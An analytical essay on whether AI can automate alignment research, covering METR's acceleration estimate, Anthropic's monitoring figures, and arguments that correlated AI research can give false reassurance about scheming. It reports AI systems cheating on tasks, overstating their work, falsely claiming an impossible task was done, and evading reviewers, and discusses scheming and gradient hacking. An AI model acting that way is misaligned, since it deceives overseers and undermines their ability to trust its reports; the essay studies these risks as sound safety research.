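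The argument shows how alignment research could keep pace with capabilities, but not that it will. An AI that could do alignment research as well as the best experts could probably also do much of the research that makes AI more capable. Leike admitted in 2022 that a system very similar to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment. He replied that machine learning research was heading for automation anyway, so work on an MVP would not change the overall pace. That is a fair answer to the objection that his plan would make things worse, but it doesn't show that alignment would keep up.

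The third premise also depends on the help being real. People who build an MVP with a flaw they can't see may end up worse off than if they had worked more slowly without it.

Carlsmith considers the possibility that neither route works. People could then decide never to build superintelligence, or look for ways to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating a human brain on a computer. Automated research would still be useful, because it could produce evidence that the danger was real. He also notes that automation might be unnecessary if alignment is easy, AI progress is slow, or governments agree on a long pause, but he would not count on any of these.

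### The two feedback loops

Carlsmith's worry about time comes from two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI systems help people build still better ones. In the safety loop, people use better AI systems to become better at handling powerful AI safely. He most fears outcomes in which the capabilities loop speeds up a great deal and the safety loop does not.

Suppose developers are three years away from building a dangerous system, and making it safe also takes three years of work. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research only, the system is ready after 18 months, when the safety researchers are halfway through. The developers must either wait another 18 months or release it with half the safety work undone. If AI had doubled the speed of safety research as well, both would have finished after 18 months.

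Safety research may not speed up that much, because AI might help with only part of it. Computer scientists use a rule called Amdahl's law for this situation:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, k is the speedup on that share, and S is the speedup of the whole job. If AI does 80% of safety research ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI could do the 80% instantly, the whole job would go only five times as fast.

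The same limit applies to capabilities research. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents at the company spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The race depends on which kind of research contains more work that only people can do. Safety research probably does, if people have to decide what to measure and what the results mean. Soares has also argued that some necessary alignment research may be hard to finish sooner, however much help people have with the rest.

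An alignment MVP requires neither hand-off nor human approval of every step. Carlsmith suggests that an automated research process could run continuously while people review its output and step in only when they find a problem. He thinks this could in principle work even with AI researchers well above human level. But the reviewers would have to stay close behind, because a mistake is harder to undo after many later experiments have relied on it.

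### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

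By this measure Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes two weaknesses the company acknowledges: developers have no standard method for such measurements, and AI systems may be poor judges of AI work. The index also doesn't show how much the tasks mattered. OpenAI's September claim concerned the kind of research its systems can do, not their share of the work, so the two companies can't be compared.

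In March 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked more hours than its employees for the first time. But hours are a poor measure of research when agents spend many of them waiting. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

A more recent, outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR found that since October 2025, scores on the company's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR's range widens to 1.3 to 3 when other uncertainties are included. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with little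 confidence in the exact figure, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress may have been slower on work that is harder to judge. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster.

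Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and imprecise questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Even so, both figures could be roughly right, because by Amdahl's law a twelvefold speed-up on just over half the work makes the whole about 1.9 times faster.

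Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap". He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

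The acceleration surprised some specialists. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration supports the main premise of early delegation because it suggests that the capabilities loop is already running. But all these figures describe AI research in general or the scores of the resulting models, not how much faster alignment research has become.

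### Whether companies would spend the labour on safety

AI systems that do research can help safety keep up with capabilities only if companies assign them to safety work. Sceptics doubt that companies will, because most of the human researchers they already employ work on making AI more capable. If it made sense to assign most AI researchers to safety, it would presumably make sense to assign most human researchers to it now.

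A company might answer that competition leaves it no choice for now. But when it builds the first human-level AI researcher, its nearest rival will probably be only a few months behind, so it could give the same answer again. It might also promise to change its priorities when its systems become nearly dangerous. The sceptics would find this promise more believable from a company that was already putting safety first.

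In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise. The higher share for AI-driven research is mildly encouraging, but most of the computing power for that research still went to other work, and a single week can't show whether the share is rising.

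Supporters can reply that a small share of resources may be enough. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment and continues to do so after AI systems take over the research, alignment research would speed up along with everything else. But the balance between alignment and capabilities would stay the same. The 5% would be enough only if it was already enough, or if alignment gains more than capabilities from the extra labour.

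Alignment research might gain more from delegation than capabilities research would. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need much less computing power, so if computing power became the main constraint, it would hold capabilities back more. He adds that this advantage could disappear if alignment researchers had to compare different ways of doing pre-training, the costly first stage of building a model. METR's findings are also discouraging, because it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop capabilities from continuing to improve.

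### Whether capabilities research is easier to automate

If a company divided its AI researchers equally between capabilities and alignment, capabilities could still advance faster because the results are easier to measure. Carlsmith describes much of capabilities research as "number go up". Developers can train a model to predict text and measure how much its predictions improve. An AI researcher can try thousands of changes and keep those that raise the score. Alignment researchers also have some numbers, such as how often a model flatters users or cheats on a task, but these are only proxies for alignment.

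Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that not all capabilities research is easy to score. It also depends on judgement about which experiments to try and how to interpret them. AI systems that cheat on coding tasks or tell researchers what they want to hear would hinder it as well as alignment research. Companies also want AI to design products, plan businesses and find treatments for cancer, and none of this work has a simple score. They have strong commercial reasons to learn how to judge it, and alignment researchers could use the same methods.

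He thinks this is only partly reassuring. If a flawed result spoils a training run, the developers can start again, but they may not get a second chance if it leads them to release a dangerous system. The methods could also arrive late. Companies might automate capabilities research first and do a lot of it before they turn to biology or medicine. By the time they learned to judge work without a score, they might be using much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme.

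A further problem is that feedback on some alignment failures may be slow to get. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes experiments in which AI agents found training methods that reduced ten known kinds of misbehaviour. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one processor, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

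An agent that needs half an hour for each attempt can make 96 attempts in two days, but only one if each attempt takes two days. Rare failures take even longer to detect. If a model does something dangerous in one out of every thousand two-day runs, researchers would need about 3,000 runs, or 6,000 days of running time, to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. They could do many of the runs at once, but they would have to pay for them all and repeat much of the work to find out whether a fix had helped. A developer needs far fewer runs to find out whether a model can usually finish a two-day project.

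Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which fixes will work, so that researchers run the expensive experiments only on the best candidates. They also suggest looking for short tests that predict the results of long ones. Both could save a lot of time. But the model has to learn from past results, and there will be few of these for failures that have just appeared.

### Slowing capabilities down

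If safety research can't speed up enough, developers can slow down capabilities research. Carlsmith calls this capability restraint and considers it important even if automation succeeds. An alignment MVP would reduce how much restraint developers need, because safety work would no longer proceed at human speed. But he thinks rushing that work while capabilities were improving very quickly would be extremely dangerous. In one version of the plan, developers would stop improving capabilities for a few years once they had AI systems of roughly human ability, and use those systems to work on safety.

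In 2026 some developers themselves began to call for restraint. According to Semafor, Anthropic said in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed.

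METR published its estimate less than two months later. Most of the period it measured came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its own advice. But the report shows why outsiders would find it hard to confirm a slowdown. METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. A company can use its newest models internally to build the next ones without releasing them.

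The prospect of automated safety research could also make restraint less likely. Carlsmith accepts that companies could use it as cover for dangerous development, and that people might become complacent about the work they still have to do. He replies that these are reasons to oppose misuse of the idea, and that people should still judge the plan on its merits. This is reasonable, but the plan may depend on companies slowing down when necessary, so judging its merits includes judging whether they would.

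### What would show that safety work is keeping up

Most published data concern capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that developers also track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace.

Anthropic could start by splitting its index into capabilities research and safety research. If Claude led a quarter of capabilities research but only a twentieth of safety research, the overall figure would not show the gap that worries Carlsmith. Safety's share of computing power would also be more informative if it were reported regularly rather than for a single week.

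The speed of repairs would be a more direct measure. Developers could record how long they take to find a new kind of misbehaviour, fix it and confirm the fix on a test that the researchers had not seen. They could then compare this with the time between models. If a fix takes four months and a more capable model arrives every two, unsolved problems will accumulate, even if each fix is excellent and AI has made the work much faster.

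The most useful measure of oversight is how much misbehaviour gets past the reviewers. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Developers could find out by planting examples of known misbehaviour among the records and measuring what proportion reach a person. If that proportion fell as the number of agents grew, oversight would be falling behind.

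## The view that honest AI researchers can still produce false reassurance

Bowkis and colleagues argue that honest mistakes by AI agents doing alignment research could alone lead developers to release a dangerously misaligned system. They assume throughout that the agents are not scheming, and they leave aside research that fails in a way people notice. Planting known misbehaviour among agents' records would show developers how often misbehaviour goes undetected, but not how often an agent does its best, reaches a wrong conclusion and convinces everyone.

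Wei Dai suggested in a forum comment that honest mistakes may be a more serious danger than lack of effort. People can tell when an AI isn't trying very hard, because it does the same on easy tasks. An AI that tries hard but can't solve the problem may produce solutions that look good to people and to itself.

### How a wrong assessment comes about

The research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment of Agent N+1. Bowkis and colleagues want this assessment to show a low risk and to be calibrated. Among many systems that a calibrated assessor gives a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred is scheming. Weather forecasters can check their calibration by counting rainy days, but developers will assess only a few systems and may never learn whether some of them were scheming.

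Alignment research requires several judgements that are hard to supervise: what results on alignment proxies imply about the real system, how to combine many pieces of evidence that may depend on one another, and which lines of research deserve more resources. Mistakes about resources can be especially hard to notice, because research that nobody did leaves no results to check.

Agents influence these judgements even while people still make them. For example, an agent that tries to provoke another model into misbehaving chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to read the transcript and what to put in the report. A person who reviews the report relies on all those choices. Most of them probably don't matter, but the reviewer can't easily tell which ones do.

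As Yudkowsky warned, training on human ratings also rewards answers that benefit from the raters' mistakes. Reviewers who make the same mistakes will tend to approve the agent's errors.

In most sciences, later work exposes errors like this. Bowkis and colleagues think this has worked well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they often aren't. In alignment, the most direct test is to release the system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the AI Security Institute, compares this to testing a drug. Giving the drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while an experiment in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient.

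The note contrasts this with training an AI to make money. A developer could start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one, and eventually let the AI run a company. Each stage is riskier and more informative than the one before, but the developer could usually try again even if the last one failed. Alignment may have no intermediate stage that is both safe and informative.

This step of the argument depends on how AI develops. A commenter on the note pointed out that progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. If misalignment also appeared gradually, developers could learn from failures that did limited damage, as OpenAI could after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a scheming system would have a reason to behave well until it could do serious harm, so developers might not see smaller failures first, even if progress were gradual.

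### Why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains undetected errors, but they give five reasons to expect the errors in AI research to be harder to find.

One reason is that training rewards work that people approve of. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, 20 of which contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 15 of the 20. If training removes the kinds of error they caught, the next 100 papers might contain only five serious errors, and reviewers would catch none of them. The research has improved, but passing review is no longer evidence that a paper is right. Further training could make matters worse by rewarding whatever helped those five papers pass.

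AI reviewers can already give false reassurance. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that reviewers' ratings can track real progress surprisingly poorly. When an AI cheats and overstates its work, it achieves less, but the result often looks better. Reviewers were much more likely to miss the cheating if nobody had told them to look for it. Redwood thinks this is partly because the reviewing models are gullible, so human experts might do better.

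AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. If the model under test can see the file name, the name reveals what the researchers are looking for. A reviewer who noticed the name could easily change it, but an agent might also give a test away through its writing style, because models can recognise who wrote a text from clues that people overlook.

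The agents' work is also likely to be more correlated, so when one agent is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong in the same way. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper with Bowkis, argues in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* that human science is reliable because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, rather than because each scientist has excellent judgement. If a thousand copies of one model all judge a faulty honesty test to be sound, their agreement adds very little to the judgement of one copy.

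Reviewers who have to get through hundreds of papers a week will check each one less carefully. More papers also create more pairs that might share a hidden flaw. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500.

Finally, people may be unable to follow the arguments. An agent that has studied millions of training runs might conclude that a method will produce an aligned superintelligence, based on patterns it can't express in human concepts. People could then check only the agent's record on other questions. Pfau thinks today's models explain their work fairly well partly because they learned from explanations people had written of similar work. There will be no such examples for research that goes beyond what people have done.

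Errors would spread further if agents began to design the measures of success as well as the research. A flaw in one measure would affect every later project that tried to improve its score on that measure.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't establish its size. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than comparable human research. As evidence that current models make errors, they cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

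### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume that a model acts out a character it picked up in training. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

The paper gives no figures for this example, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the assessor starts from even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each paper favours "not scheming" by 3 to 1, meaning that a favourable result is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. All ten results are favourable. If the papers are independent, the assessor can multiply the odds:

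odds of not scheming = 3^10 = 59,049 to 1

risk of scheming = 1 / (59,049 + 1) ≈ 0.0017%

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would look favourable whether or not the agent was scheming. For simplicity, suppose also that the papers always look favourable when the agent is safe. When the assumption is true, each paper about a scheming agent therefore has a one in three chance of looking favourable.

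P(ten favourable papers | not scheming) = 1

P(ten favourable papers | scheming) = 0.9 × (1/3)^10 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10002

risk of scheming = 0.10002 / (1 + 0.10002) ≈ 9.1%

The risk is more than 5,000 times higher than it seemed, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the assumption is false. More papers that rely on the same assumption would therefore barely reduce the risk, as the table shows.

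| Evidence, all of it favourable | Risk of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.0017% |
| Ten papers with one shared assumption, 10% likely to be false | 9.1% |
| Twenty papers with the same shared assumption | 9.1% |
| Ten papers with one shared assumption, 1% likely to be false | 1.0% |
| Two groups of five papers, each with its own assumption, 10% likely to be false | 1.1% |

Splitting the same ten papers between two unrelated methods reduces the risk far more than writing ten more papers with the old method. The 9.1% estimate is also on the low side. If a safe agent produced a favourable paper only 90% of the time, and a scheming one 30% of the time, the risk would be about 19%, because ten favourable results out of ten would be some evidence that the method always produces favourable results.

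Real assessments would be harder, because nobody would know the 10%. Some shared assumptions are obvious, such as two papers' use of the same technique for reading a model's internals. Others are less obvious because they come from the agents' common training data or from biases that all the reviewers share. Checking the papers in pairs isn't enough either, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, knowing the first result doesn't help predict the second, or whether the two match, but any two of these facts determine the third.

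The connections can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model influences its own training, perhaps to keep its goals from changing. If Agent N+1 became able to do this, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

A commenter on the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted on LessWrong compared this to the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had priced bundles of loans with a formula called the Gaussian copula, which required an estimate of how likely the loans were to default together. They based that estimate on a period when house prices had only risen. The commenter doubted that a better way of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody inside the system had a reason to question the framing of the problem. This limits the calculation above, since an assessor can assign a probability only to an assumption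 that someone has noticed.

Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes draw a network of probabilities to show how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think this might help. They are less hopeful about asking an agent to choose a few key papers so that there is less to combine, because people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Another commenter had built a prototype interface that listed the assumptions and datasets that projects shared, so that a fault in one dataset would count against every project that used it, but had not yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

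### Training agents on easier tasks

If people can't reliably reward good work on a hard task, developers could train agents on an easier one and hope the skill carries over. For example, developers may want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because anyone can compare a prediction with a result. To predict well, the agent might have to learn what makes models behave honestly.

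Bowkis and colleagues object that this training can be no better than the tests. If every model recognises the prompts in an honesty test, an agent could predict the scores perfectly by learning how models behave when they think they are being tested. Developers would also struggle to check whether the skill had carried over, because they would need a reliable way to judge the agent's experiments. If they had one, they could have used it in training.

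Some people expect that training models on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will make them good at uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that models probably learned to write well from direct feedback, because people are good judges of writing. So although models' good writing may look like an example of this transfer, it is little evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

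They are less worried that an agent will lose its skill when it moves from training to real work, because developers can keep training it on that work. The larger problem is that no theory predicts which skills carry over to which tasks. Without one, developers need better ways to evaluate the hard tasks directly.

### Using AI to help people judge

Developers could start with simple improvements, such as choosing and training judges carefully or requiring agents to point out the important decisions in their work. They could also use the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately, see a summary of the others' opinions, and revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to help but not be enough, which leaves scalable oversight as the remaining option.

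Marie Buhl, who also co-wrote the paper, explained in comments posted as Marie_DB why debate might improve human judgement. The judge sees criticisms that people might never have thought of but can still evaluate. In the version she favours, the debaters choose which small claim the judge decides. A debater could lose because of a single inconsistency, so it would be harder to hide a bad argument among many good ones. Buhl was unsure whether honesty would be the winning strategy, and she worried that the debaters might collude.

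According to UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the other requirements for debate include good human input, some assurance that the debaters have explored enough alternative strategies, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are arguments so complicated that an honest debater can't locate the flaw. Even then, the sketch covers only low-stakes uses, which don't include releasing a much more capable system.

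Bowkis and colleagues find two gaps that matter especially for safety assessments. One is that the smaller questions may still be hard. A judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about Agent N+1, and experts could disagree. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

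The other gap is in combining the answers. Debate usually treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so one false step is enough to defeat it. A safety assessment is made of probabilities that depend on one another. In the illustration, the judge could correctly uphold all ten papers in debate, and someone could still combine them into a risk of 0.0017% by treating them as independent. An opponent could attack that assumption, but a person would then have to judge how far the papers depend on one another, which is the question people find hard.

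In Pfau's later notes on debate experiments, methods resembling debate were about 20 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote among answers. Most of the benefit of extra criticisms and rebuttals came from averaging the judge's scores over them. Choosing the most damaging criticism added little, except in one coding experiment. Averaging cancels errors that differ between samples, so it would not remove an error that all the samples share.

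Irving and Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate alignment research while combining theory with experiments. The founders hope each approach will catch false progress that the other misses. They say even a formal proof would not give full confidence, because their theories will be simplified. They are also "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AIs aren't scheming.

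### Whether human research has the same faults

Most of this argument could also be made against human researchers. They share assumptions and write papers they hope reviewers will like, and whole fields have been wrong for decades. If an assessment written by people would also contain hidden errors, it may seem unfair to hold AI to a higher standard.

Bowkis and colleagues would agree about the human errors, but they claim that AI would make them worse. Pfau's point about diversity is the best support for this claim. But current alignment research may not be very diverse either. Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has settled on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. Developers could also recover some diversity by having one company's model check the work of another's, as Resolution plans to do. However, models trained on much of the same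 text may share some mistakes.

The other reasons vary in strength. Reviewers can learn to look for unfamiliar mistakes, and Redwood's experience suggests that telling them what to look for helps. Carlsmith also notes that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, which much alignment research resembles. The volume of AI research is a stronger reason for doubt, because AI might outpace human readers by a far larger margin than any human field has. So the comparison with people gives reason to doubt human assessments too, but no reason to doubt AI-written ones less.

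A commenter on LessWrong objected that people already allow for unreliable sources. They would know that some AI papers were bad but not which ones, so they would give all of them less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change their opinions only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort, and people will stay closer to their original opinions than to false certainty.

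Careful readers would probably discount each paper, but how they apply the discount matters. Suppose they trust each paper so little that it favours "not scheming" by only 1.1 to 1. If they still treat the papers as independent, a hundred of them lower their estimate of the risk of scheming from 50% to about 0.007%. To prevent this, they would need to limit how far the whole body of work could move them, however many papers it contained. A company eager to release its next model may not want to set that limit.

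An engineer who tests robots and other physical AI systems made a narrower objection. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they have missed. This makes part of a vague judgement about whether a system behaves acceptably measurable. The engineer conceded that this method doesn't help with correlated evidence or show whether a proxy has anything to do with alignment. It also works poorly when a system behaves differently because it is being measured.

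Another objection is that the paper criticises the wrong plan. Many people hope that AI systems will build a whole theory of alignment from scratch, not just test the next model. But people might still accept a persuasive but wrong theory.

### How to test for hidden errors

To measure how often reviewers miss errors, researchers need problems whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that experts set tasks that they can judge but non-experts can't, and then see how well non-experts do with AI help. They also suggest using projects finished after a model's training cutoff, so the results can't be in its training data.

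In one proposed test, a red team instructs an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers. A blue team then looks for them with the help of other agents. Because the red team knows where the errors are, the researchers can see how many and which kinds the blue team misses, and compare methods of review.

Suppose the red team plants 100 errors and the blue team finds 60 of them, along with 30 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers contained about 50 genuine errors, and about 20 remain. This estimate would be useful but could be too low. Errors that have survived training on human approval may be harder to spot than errors an agent inserts on request. A red team also can't plant a false assumption that it shares with everyone else.

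*Preparing for Automated Alignment* discusses a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI work, without telling them it is faulty, and see whether they notice. It argues that a bad result would be more informative than a good one, because researchers who miss fairly simple flaws should not be expected to catch complicated ones. The proposal's author now thinks that most of it would not work in its current form, but that a similar approach might.

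To test whether agents can combine sound papers correctly, which hiding errors in papers would not show, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having the agents forecast groups of related events. In an election, for example, a candidate who does worse than the polls predicted in one region will often do worse in others. An agent that treated the regions as independent would be far too sure of the overall winner, and this overconfidence would become clear over enough elections.

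They also suggest having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain the same findings. The researchers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. This could save reviewers a great deal of reading, but if the original papers all relied on the same false assumption, the new studies could repeat it and still get a perfect score.

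## Whether people can judge research they could not have done

Wentworth and Yudkowsky think people are poor judges of work they could not have done. Leike and Paulson answer that checking is usually easier than doing. Both claims could be true, since a reviewer might need only an afternoon to check a paper that took a year to write and still miss most of its errors. Delegation is safe only if checking is reliable enough for whatever depends on the result.

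Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and developers want fewer than 1% of the results they accept to be wrong. If reviewers never reject a sound result, they can let through at most nine wrong ones (9 of 909), so they must catch at least 91 of the 100. Developers could accept a much lower catch rate when choosing which experiment to run next, because a bad choice wastes a few days, but they may need a higher one when deciding whether to release a powerful system.

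### Numbers, normal science and argument

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they ask whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. He includes mathematics here because people can check it reliably. In conceptual research, people have no experiment or proof to turn to, so they can only think and argue. The difficulty of the idea doesn't matter. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

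Alignment research includes all of these. Reducing how often a model flatters its users means improving a number. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. This is normal science, since other researchers can repeat the training and test rival explanations. Marks and colleagues (2025) also did normal science when they examined whether auditing methods could detect hidden objectives in language models. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to supervise AI through debate was conceptual when they published it, although researchers can now test it. A safety case, the argument that a new system is safe to use, may cite hundreds of experiments, but someone still has to do the conceptual work of deciding what they jointly imply.

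Carlsmith expects people to be able to delegate the empirical and formally checkable work first. Scientists have a good record where they can experiment or prove things, and a weaker one where they can't. Economists, for example, often have to rely on existing data. Alignment researchers are unusually well placed by this standard, because they can study both a model's behaviour and its internals, and their experiments run at the speed of computers. In philosophy and futurism, experts tend to keep disagreeing.

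Once AI agents can do empirical research as well as the best people, Carlsmith would use them to look for better ways to judge conceptual research. Like Bowkis and colleagues, he suggests testing how well non-experts do with AI help on problems that experts can judge, such as those in string theory. The agents could also run a simulated society and test whether an AI can forecast what happens in it. The experimenters would know the right answers, so they could tell which methods of judging worked.

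The step from these experiments to a real safety case is weak. Carlsmith admits that known answers are harder to find in the fields most like conceptual alignment research. A method that helps people evaluate string theory might fail on a question where the experts are all biased toward the wrong answer. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, just as they might build an AI physicist without first advancing physics. But they would still need a sound argument that the MVP was safe.

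### What expert reviewers catch

People can judge research by examining the work or by examining whatever produced it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. A physicist could judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by finding out who wrote it and how other physicists had reviewed it.

The simplest output-focused method is for experts to read the work. They can catch a bad inference, a poorly chosen experiment or a claim that goes beyond the data, but they miss many errors. In controlled trials described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors experimenters had planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. *FLAWS* (2025) cites studies in which experts missed major errors and recommended acceptance. If reviewers caught 30 of the 100 wrong results in the example above,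 about 7% of the results they accepted would be wrong.

People who could not have done the research would presumably judge it less well than reviewers from the same field. But a conference reviewer may have only a few hours for a paper, while a developer could have a team spend weeks checking an important result.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave reviewers much better conditions. They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had an AI agent investigate each one. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control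 them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how a model that works on tables of data could detect a change in the character of the data.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running costs and separate credit for processors. They did all the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The graders thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections.

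The agents' main failing was poor judgement. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that none existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". A reader who knew the field less well might have accepted the conclusion. Safety researchers draw the same kind of conclusion when they report that they looked for deception and found none.

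An AI reviewer found many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this reviewer saw only bad papers, so it might have rejected good ones too.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and some of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. But the experiment could not show whether people can judge research beyond their own ability, because the graders had already done the research.

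*FARS* (2026) has a much larger sample. An automated system wrote 166 short machine learning papers, 13 of them on AI safety and alignment, for about $1,120 each. Fifty-five volunteer experts reviewed 140 of the papers, with access to the code, logs and raw results. The average score was 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 means accept. Reviewers reported integrity problems, such as invented results or methods that didn't match the code, in 39 papers. For at least 31 of these, only one reviewer reported a problem, though some may have had only one reviewer. The study can't show how many problems there were that no reviewer noticed.

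Access to the code and logs probably made a large difference. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that Luo and colleagues tested how well audits find hidden methodological flaws in AI-written research. On a balanced set of cases, audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while audits that also used the records of the work were right 81.5% of the time.

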